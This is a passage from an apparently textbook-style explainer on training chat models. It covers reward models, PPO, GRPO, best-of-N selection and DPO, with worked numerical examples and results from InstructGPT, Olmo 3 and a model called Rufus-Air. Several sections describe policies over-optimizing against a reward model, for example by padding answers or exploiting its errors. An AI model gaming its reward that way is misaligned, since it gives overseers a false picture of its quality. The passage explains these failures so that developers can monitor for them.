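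Accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models, one public and one proprietary, on pairs of answers to users' prompts, counting only pairs with a clear human preference. The public model chose the preferred answer 71% of the time in mathematics but only 57% in coding. The proprietary model did better in every category, with 88% in mathematics and 74% in coding. A developer who looked only at the average could miss that a reward model is barely better than guessing on some requests.

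Researchers now use shared benchmarks to compare reward models, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes several. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 test cases, and in most of them the model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses, written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and tests whether a judge can tell which response in each pair is factually or logically correct. A reward model that predicts people's preferences well can still fail this kind of test, because people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

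Reward models often score longer responses too highly. Longer responses often contain more useful detail, so people choose them more often, and a reward model can learn to give credit for length itself. If labelers preferred the longer response in 60% of comparisons, a program that always picked the response with more words would be 60% accurate. A simple check is to measure accuracy separately on the pairs where people preferred the shorter response. A model that relies on length will do much worse on these.

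A stricter test makes an answer longer without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists, had a model reword the items, and added the reworded items to the original answers. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. In *RM-Bench* (2024), Yantao Liu and colleagues compared short correct answers with long, heavily formatted wrong ones. The leading reward models chose the correct answer 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

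In *A Long Way to Go*, Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over instruction tuning, as measured by another language model's preferences. That measurement is also in doubt, since the judging model may itself have been biased toward longer answers. A policy that learns to pad its answers for a higher reward is an example of over-optimization.

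### When people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one underlying quality score and that people's choices vary randomly around it. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1, so the model predicts they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The reward model also can't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Suppose half of all users strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones. The best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if nobody cared about length. If 60% prefer short answers, the short answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximizes the score would then give everyone short answers, including the 40% who prefer long ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that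 following the average labeler may be wrong in such cases. For example, they suggest that when a text affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

A developer has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, how to check their answers, and whether to average out their disagreements or preserve them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that existing pipelines make these choices very differently, and that technical reports often give only part of the reasoning or none.

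Some recorded preferences may not be real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. They found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions, so collecting more answers wouldn't cancel out the error. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. But removing them also changes who is represented, and the remaining annotators aren't necessarily right.

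Some disagreements disappear once the user says what kind of answer they want. A good reward model should change its ranking to suit the request. Most benchmarks can't test this because, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes, they use general standards of quality such as correctness and helpfulness. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test from 1,097 sets of four responses that differed in style. Each response was the best choice for its own version of the prompt. In one set, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery called for a short, formal answer, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop called for a long, casual one.

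Of the 24 reward models tested, the best chose correctly between two responses 70% of the time. The highest rate for picking the right response out of four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the prompts stated fairly clearly what the user wanted. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected only a fifth of them, so the exact scores may not carry over to real users.

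## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Once a reward model can score any response, a developer can use it to train the chat model. The instruction-tuned model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty usually limits how far the trained model's output probabilities move from those of the original instruction-tuned model.

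### The objective and its best solution

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of writing response y, q(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training tries to maximize

J = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term is the expected reward and the second is the KL penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

J = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (q(y) · e^(r(y)/β)) ).

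The quantities q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when the policy equals π*. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(reward/beta) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

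Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | Best probability, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | Best probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 10.92 | 0.80 |

The reference model has an expected reward of 0.70. The best policy reaches 1.35 with a divergence of 0.32 when beta is 1, and 1.76 with a divergence of 0.92 when beta is 0.5. Adding the same number to every reward does not change the best policy, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

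Developers often use a much smaller beta, such as the 0.02 used for InstructGPT. At that value, if one response scores one point higher than another, which corresponds to labelers preferring it 73% of the time, the best policy would multiply its odds against the other by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. No real run gets close to that policy. With such a small beta, the length of the run and the size of its steps also limit how far the policy moves.

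Since the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, a response with a probability of zero stays at zero, and training may never sample one that is very rare. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models only for producing a particular movie quote. A model that already produced the quote about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a slow start, but one that began at about 0.5% never learned. When the reward gave partial credit for similar text, training could teach behavior the starting model almost never showed. Reward models also give graded scores, so this problem should be less severe in RLHF than with all-or-nothing rewards.

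### One prompt through one update

A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z, so training approaches the best policy by sampling. The basic tool is the policy gradient. The gradient of the expected reward equals the average of

r(y) · ∇ ln π(y)

over responses that the policy itself writes. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that raises the log probability of response y fastest, and instruction tuning follows the same direction for a labeler's answer. A policy-gradient step is therefore much like instruction tuning on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward.

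Using raw rewards makes the updates very noisy. If every response has a positive score, the update raises the probability of whichever responses were sampled, including poor ones. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would typically get on that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen response can greatly reduce the noise without changing the average gradient, because the response probabilities always add up to 1.

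In the earlier example with three answers, a policy that still matches the reference model might write the five responses A, B, A, C and A. Their rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Response | Reward | Advantage | Advantage divided by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (three times) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 1.4 | 1.75 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the policy has three parameters, one for each answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. With a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large, the update lowers A's parameter by 0.45 and raises B's by 0.10 and C's by 0.35. The probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.34, 0.35 and 0.30. The expected reward rises from 0.70 to 0.96.

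The KL penalty had no effect on this step because the policy and the reference model were still the same, but it affects the next one. The penalized reward for a response is r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/q(y)). With a β of 0.5, the reward for C falls from 2 to 1.79, while the reward for A rises from 0 to 0.19 because the policy now produces A less often than the reference model does. As training continues, the penalized rewards move closer together. At the best solution all three equal 1.31, so no answer has an advantage and the policy stops changing on average.

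A real model uses the same parameters to produce every response to every prompt. An update that makes a clear explanation of photosynthesis more likely can therefore also improve an explanation of inflation, but it can also make unrelated responses worse.

### PPO and GRPO

Writing responses takes much of the time in a run, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, adjusts for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it. For an advantage A, PPO maximizes

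min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Ouyang and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for InstructGPT, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

After the update in the example, the ratios are 0.68 for A, 1.18 for B and 1.52 for C. In a second step on the same five responses, clipping would prevent any further push on C, because its ratio is above 1.2, and on A, because its ratio is below 0.8. B would still become more likely. Clipping applies only when a probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction, so if A had become more likely instead, the full gradient would push it down.

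PPO usually gets its baseline from a value network, a second model that predicts the final reward from the text written so far. Suppose it predicts 0.5 halfway through a response and 0.9 after the next sentence. Ignoring the KL penalty, that sentence has an advantage of about 0.4, even though the reward model hasn't scored anything yet. PPO can therefore give credit to particular parts of a response. But the value network takes up memory, and its predictions can be wrong.

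Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use this network. As in the example, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the group's average reward is the baseline. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if an excellent answer contains one bad sentence, training reinforces that sentence too. The usual version of GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, while PPO normally subtracts it from the reward.

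Dividing by the standard deviation, as in the last column of the example, is part of the original GRPO, but it removes information about how much the rewards differed. If the rewards had been 0, 0.1 and 0.2, that column would be the same. Chang and colleagues dropped this step when they trained Rufus-Air to search the web, because their judge's scores were noisy. In a comparison where nothing else differed, the version without division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions over the run, while the version with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

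The way a program averages the loss matters too. If each response counts equally, each token in a short response has more influence than each token in a long one. A bad answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalized less per token than a bad answer of 100, which can favor long bad answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common alternatives, counting every token in the batch equally or dividing by a fixed maximum length.

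Clipping can stop a token whose ratio is outside the limits from contributing to the update, even if the token is a rare but important step in an argument. Some newer algorithms calculate one ratio for the whole response, while others limit each token's weight but keep its gradient. Developers have used these algorithms mainly for large mixture-of-experts models, where the ratios for single tokens can be unstable.

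### Selecting the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and a program returns the one with the highest score.

With the three answers above and N = 4, the program returns A only if all four responses are A, with probability 0.5⁴, or 0.06. It returns C if at least one response is C, with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. Otherwise it returns B, with probability 0.35. The expected reward is 1.53 and the divergence from the reference model is 0.56. The best policy with the same divergence, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.72, has an expected reward of 1.55, so in this case selection does almost as well as perfect training.

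The divergence under best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for 4 responses and 1.84 for 16, so selection is a fairly cautious way to use a reward model. Developers can also use it to test the reward model with little compute before a long training run. If people dislike the selected responses, the reward model needs work.

The disadvantage is that every answer takes N times as much computation for as long as the model is in use. Selection also helps little when good responses are very rare. If only one response in a thousand is good, the model needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of writing one. Reinforcement learning can make such responses more common over many updates, if the responses it finds along the way earn better scores. Developers sometimes combine the two ideas by fine-tuning a model on the selected responses.

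### The InstructGPT run

Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on about 31,000 different prompts, all from OpenAI's customers. The run lasted 256,000 episodes, each a single response of up to about 1,000 tokens, so each prompt came up about eight times. They collected responses in batches of 512, divided each batch into eight parts, and took one gradient step on each part, for about 4,000 steps in all.

The value network started as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model. The policy started as a version of GPT-3 trained on two passes through the labelers' demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in.

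Because the KL penalty applied to every token, small deductions added up. With a beta of 0.02, if the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, the penalty lowered the reward by 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. Two hundred such tokens would lower it by 2.8 points, more than the difference between a good and a bad response in many comparisons. People gave low ratings to models trained with a beta of 0 or 2. The best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

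Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. For the two smaller models, with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every run without pretraining text failed when the rate was above about 0.000008.

With these settings, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 73% of the time over one that had only instruction tuning. The run used only about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, which shows why developers found the method attractive, though that figure excludes the labelers' work and OpenAI's earlier research.

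### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tasks it could do before, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. If this loss is large, people have a reason to keep using models that are more capable but less likely to follow instructions. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
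|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows the results of a remedy. With each PPO update, Ouyang and colleagues also calculated a next-token update on text from GPT-3's pretraining data and added the two together. They used eight pretraining examples for every episode and multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8. This recovered most of the losses in the table, and labelers liked the responses about as much as before, but training took twice as long.

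A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. When the team raised beta to 2, a hundred times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on the two reading tests still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty probably falls short because it compares the models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use, while pretraining text covers far more of them.

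Even with pretraining text mixed in, the largest model scored 15.2 on DROP when the prompt contained no solved examples, compared with GPT-3's 27.5. Instruction tuning alone had already lowered the score to 15.8, so reinforcement learning wasn't the main cause. The added text made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, the largest model gave answers that were both true and informative 69% of the time with the added text and 75% without it. For the smallest model, the figures were 29% and 52%. The web text may have preserved some common misconceptions along with the model's reading skills.

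### The Rufus-Air run

Chang and colleagues made RLHF the last of Rufus-Air's eight stages because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit. They included it because the model's answers had become longer during earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The team took the prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. After removing entries with missing, empty or otherwise broken responses, the team had 75,815 prompts. It did not use the collection's human preference labels, so people influenced this stage only through the data used to train the reward model.

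In each round of GRPO, the policy generated five responses to each of 768 prompts, and the team took two gradient steps on the results. A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only if those scores were positive. The team released the version from round 29. By then the policy had generated about 111,000 responses, fewer than half as many as in InstructGPT's run.

The team measured the effect with Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests from users of a public chatbot-comparison site. Claude Sonnet 4 compared each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. GLM-4.5-Air, the other developer's model built on the same base, still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. These figures depend on the judgments of a single AI model.

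There was little sign of an alignment tax. During the run, scores on two mathematics competitions and a test of following precise instructions changed by at most 1.3 points. In the team's separate evaluations, scores on two of three web-search tests barely changed after RLHF, while the score on the third, Seal-0, fell from 54.0 to 51.4.

The team had less success with other prompts. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. With HelpSteer3, a more varied collection, the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions or tool use were unsuitable because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met all the requirements. Chang and colleagues describe these failures only in words, so it is hard to judge how large they were.

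HelpSteer3 had looked promising beforehand because, when the team scored the responses already in each collection, it had the widest average gap between preferred and rejected ones, 6.7 points compared with 4.2 for HH-RLHF. But a reward model can separate the responses in an existing dataset and still be a poor guide to the new ones a policy writes, so a short trial run is a better test of a prompt collection than this gap.

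### What to watch during a run

The average reward should rise, fairly quickly at first and then more slowly. If it stays flat, the learning rate may be too low, or the responses to each prompt may be too similar for the algorithm to learn from their differences. A rising reward shows that the optimization works, but the responses may still be getting worse, because a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

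Developers therefore track the reward and the KL divergence together. A sudden jump in the divergence often means the steps are too large. If the policy keeps moving away from the reference model while the reward barely improves, it makes sense to stop training or raise beta.

Response length is the easiest warning sign to check, since reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers. It also helps to track how many responses reach the length limit, because a reward model may score cut-off answers unpredictably. The usual solution is to score only finished responses and give the others a fixed penalty.

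Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. For the three answers in the example, it is 1.03 under the reference model and 0.59 under the best policy with a beta of 0.5. Some decline is normal, but if entropy approaches zero, the policy produces nearly the same response every time, which leaves nothing to compare. Rising entropy can mean the text is becoming more random. In the search training for Rufus-Air, entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without a KL penalty. With a small penalty, it rose only to 0.94, and scores on held-out questions also improved.

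Tests on held-out prompts show whether the improvement extends beyond the training set. During Rufus-Air's RLHF stage, Chang and colleagues scored responses to Arena-Hard prompts every five steps, using the same reward model as in training. This can expose a policy that does well only on familiar prompts, but not errors in the reward model, which affect both scores. To find those errors, a developer needs people or a different judge to compare responses from several points in the run, as well as tests of skills the model learned earlier, such as coding and mathematics.

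## Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chat model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model or generating responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best policy under a KL penalty implies a reward for every response, so a developer can fit the policy to the comparisons directly.

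### Deriving the loss

As the previous section showed, the best policy for a reward r, a reference model q and a penalty coefficient β is

π(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Multiplying both sides by Z, dividing by q(y) and taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · ln( π(y)/q(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for every response to a given prompt. When one reward is subtracted from the other, β · ln Z cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the probability of the labeler's choice becomes

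σ( β · [ ln( π(w)/q(w) ) − ln( π(l)/q(l) ) ] ).

The three-answer example from the previous section confirms this. With a β of 1, the best policy raised the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.529 and lowered that of B from 0.3 to 0.292. The log ratios are 0.97 and −0.03, and their difference of 1 equals the difference between the rewards of C and B.

DPO puts the policy being trained into this formula and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability above, and the quantity inside σ is called the margin.

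Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1, relative to the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, the implied probability of the labeler's choice is 0.57, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

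A gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ ln π(w) − ∇ ln π(l) ].

The part in brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the factor σ(−margin), which is 0.43 in the example, gives larger updates to pairs ranked in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this factor.

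### Choosing beta

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in RLHF. The labeler's choice gets a probability of 73% when the two log ratios differ by 10 if β is 0.1, but by only 2 if β is 0.5. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes β as the most sensitive setting in DPO and uses the original default of 0.1. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with a β of 0.5.

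For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a β of 5, but with a length-normalized version of DPO. Standard DPO adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so long responses can produce large margins. The length-normalized version divides each response's log ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a β of 5 in this version has the same effect as 0.025 in the standard one. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe, compared standard DPO, length-normalized DPO and another variant, SimPO. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting model overall.

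### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO trains only the policy, with no reward model or value network. The reference model's probabilities for the fixed training responses never change. A developer can therefore calculate them once in advance, as the experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did, and then remove the reference model from memory. The policy also doesn't need to generate responses during training.

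However, the policy gets feedback only on responses collected earlier. If it develops a new fault during training, the data may contain no pair that shows it. The pairs may also come from other models and look little like what the policy produces.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of such a mismatch. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned on the Alpaca examples and trained it on a separate set of safety comparisons. After DPO, 55.4% of its responses were safe. Tuning the model on safe responses from the comparison data before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without that extra step.

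### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. If the log probability of the preferred answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 5, the margin is 0.3 and the loss 0.55, as in the earlier example. But the preferred answer is only about one-seventh as likely as before, and the lost probability has gone to other responses.

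Xu and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero. In the only comparison, A is preferred to B. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has a probability of zero, so a policy that gives A 0.1 and C 0.9 minimizes it, even though nobody judged C. With PPO, the KL penalty for producing C would be infinite.

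In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. It occurred even when they trained a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When the two answers had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

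Similar pairs are common in real data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) points to UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the best response. The same study found displacement on test pairs as well as training pairs. Displacement isn't always harmful, because the probability may go to other good answers, such as the same explanation in different words.

Training can make the preferred answers less probable even while the loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs look normal. To detect this, a developer should plot the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers separately, on pairs held out of training. If the preferred answers are losing probability, the developer should read what the model now writes and test the skills it had before this training.

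One remedy is to add an instruction-tuning loss on the preferred answers. *GroupDPO* (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a variant of DPO that uses eight responses per prompt. Without the added loss, the model's average on six mathematics tests fell from 38.2 early in training to zero by the end. With it, the average peaked at 50.6 and ended at 46.5, so stopping early still helped.

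### Comparisons with PPO

The first results favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite on a wider range of tasks. Their iterative DPO repeats a cycle in which the current model writes new responses, a reward model or program tests label them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The chat and safety results are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming results for Code Llama 34B.

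| Task and measure | Instruction tuning | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems, five attempts | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests, ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

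DPO reached 95.8% in a run where the team had removed pairs whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe. When GPT-4 compared chat responses from the two methods directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest ties. For the contest problems, the DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs from an existing dataset, and it wrote many meaningless fragments of code.

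The two papers probably disagree partly because of how well each team ran PPO. With batches of 64, Xu and colleagues' PPO model solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as before training. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. A poorly tuned PPO run could easily make DPO look better by comparison.

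The tasks also differ, since a short summary can be acceptable in many versions, while one wrong line can ruin a program. In the programming tasks, every new program the model wrote during PPO could be tested, so the reward was nearly perfect. Those results therefore provide little evidence about PPO with a flawed reward model. Even with a nearly perfect reward, PPO didn't always help. The 7-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 30.0% of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after it. The evidence favors a well-tuned PPO run for difficult tasks with a reliable reward, but the advantage in ordinary chat is smaller and was measured by automatic judges.

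### Pairs from the current model

Iterative DPO did better than ordinary DPO on chat because its response pairs came from the model being trained. Such pairs are called on-policy, while pairs from other models or an old dataset are called off-policy. New pairs also have to be judged, so a developer again has to generate responses and use a reward model or another judge. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise that takes less work, in which the developer generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes it with existing data.

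*OffSeeker* (2026) used a single batch of this kind to train an agent to research questions on the web, a task for which reinforcement learning is expensive. The instruction-tuned model made several attempts at each task. The team paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, which gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 pairs in total after filtering.

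*P²-DPO* (2026), a study of models that also read images, argues that on-policy pairs are necessary because DPO cannot teach a response the reference model would never write. Xu and colleagues' three-answer example shows that the loss doesn't strictly impose this limit, but very unlikely answers are still a problem in practice. Suppose a preferred answer starts with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and its log probability rises by 20, while the rejected answer's stays the same. With a β of 0.1, the margin is then 2 and the gradient's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Training has mostly stopped raising the answer's probability, which is still only about 5 × 10⁻²², far too low for the model to write it in practice.

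On-policy data isn't always better, though. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) trained three models for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Llama 3 did better with on-policy pairs throughout, Phi-2 did better with off-policy pairs, and Zephyr benefited from on-policy pairs only after a first round of off-policy ones. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs examples of good behavior it doesn't yet produce, and can later learn from differences among its own answers.

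### Olmo 3's strong and weak answers

For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used entirely off-policy pairs. Qwen3 32B generated every preferred response, and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, generated every rejected one. No judge checked individual pairs. The method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model's responses being better on average, and on the idea that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response.

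A test on a 7-billion-parameter development model supports this. Before the preference stage, the model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further instruction tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses lowered the average to 64.5, although Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. DPO on the same responses, paired with the weak ones, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 32B's responses were worse than the demonstrations Olmo had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped.

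The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models before and after DPO. Olmo 3.1 Instruct is the version that answers without writing out its reasoning.

| Test | Think, before | Think, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | 66.2 | 70.7 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 30.6 | 51.1 |
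| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| MMLU exam | 85.3 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

The Instruct data also included pairs chosen by a GPT model acting as judge. At first the team updated the pipeline from Olmo 2 with a better judge and better models to write the responses. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the new data gave an average of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. Most of the responses were now good, so the two responses in a pair differed little in quality. Always including responses from weak models and taking the worst response as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the strong-and-weak Qwen pairs raised it to 60.4.

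*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes instead that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. The two results may apply to different situations. Olmo's preferred responses were already good, so making the rejected ones worse was the easiest way to increase the contrast between them.

More pairs didn't always help either. Scores for chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising beyond that, so the team treated dataset size as a setting to tune. Adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores.

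The larger Qwen model also wrote longer answers, so DPO taught Olmo to be wordy. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores on some mathematics tests, but the team almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the model themselves.

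### Why Rufus-Air used reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues considered DPO for Rufus-Air's final stage but chose reinforcement learning so that the reward would apply to the model's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset. The difference could matter because the responses in HH-RLHF, the source of their prompts, come from much older models and average only 79 tokens when preferred and 73 when rejected. DPO on those pairs would have compared answers that Rufus-Air was unlikely to write, and it couldn't have penalized the long-winded answers the team wanted to correct. Fresh pairs of Rufus-Air's own responses, scored by the same reward model, would have avoided this problem, so Rufus-Air's gains from reinforcement learning don't show that every form of DPO would have done worse.

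## Rewards a program can check, and the order of the stages

For some tasks, a program can check whether the result is right, so the developer needs neither people's preferences nor a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the outcome of that check as the reward. The rest of the training works much as in RLHF, often with GRPO as the algorithm.

### One mathematics problem

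One problem from the 2025 AIME competition is to count the pairs of whole numbers (x, y), each between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side equals (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions. Two end in 117, three end in 118 because they count (0, 0) twice, and three end in other wrong numbers. The program gives the first two a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25, so without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the solutions ending in 117 have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Because the program checks only the final answer, a solution whose only mistake is counting (0, 0) twice gets the same penalty as one that makes no sense, and a solution that reaches 117 through faulty reasoning gets full credit.

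If all eight solutions were right, or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 16 attempts, this is almost 100% when p is 0.5 but only 15% when p is 0.01.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

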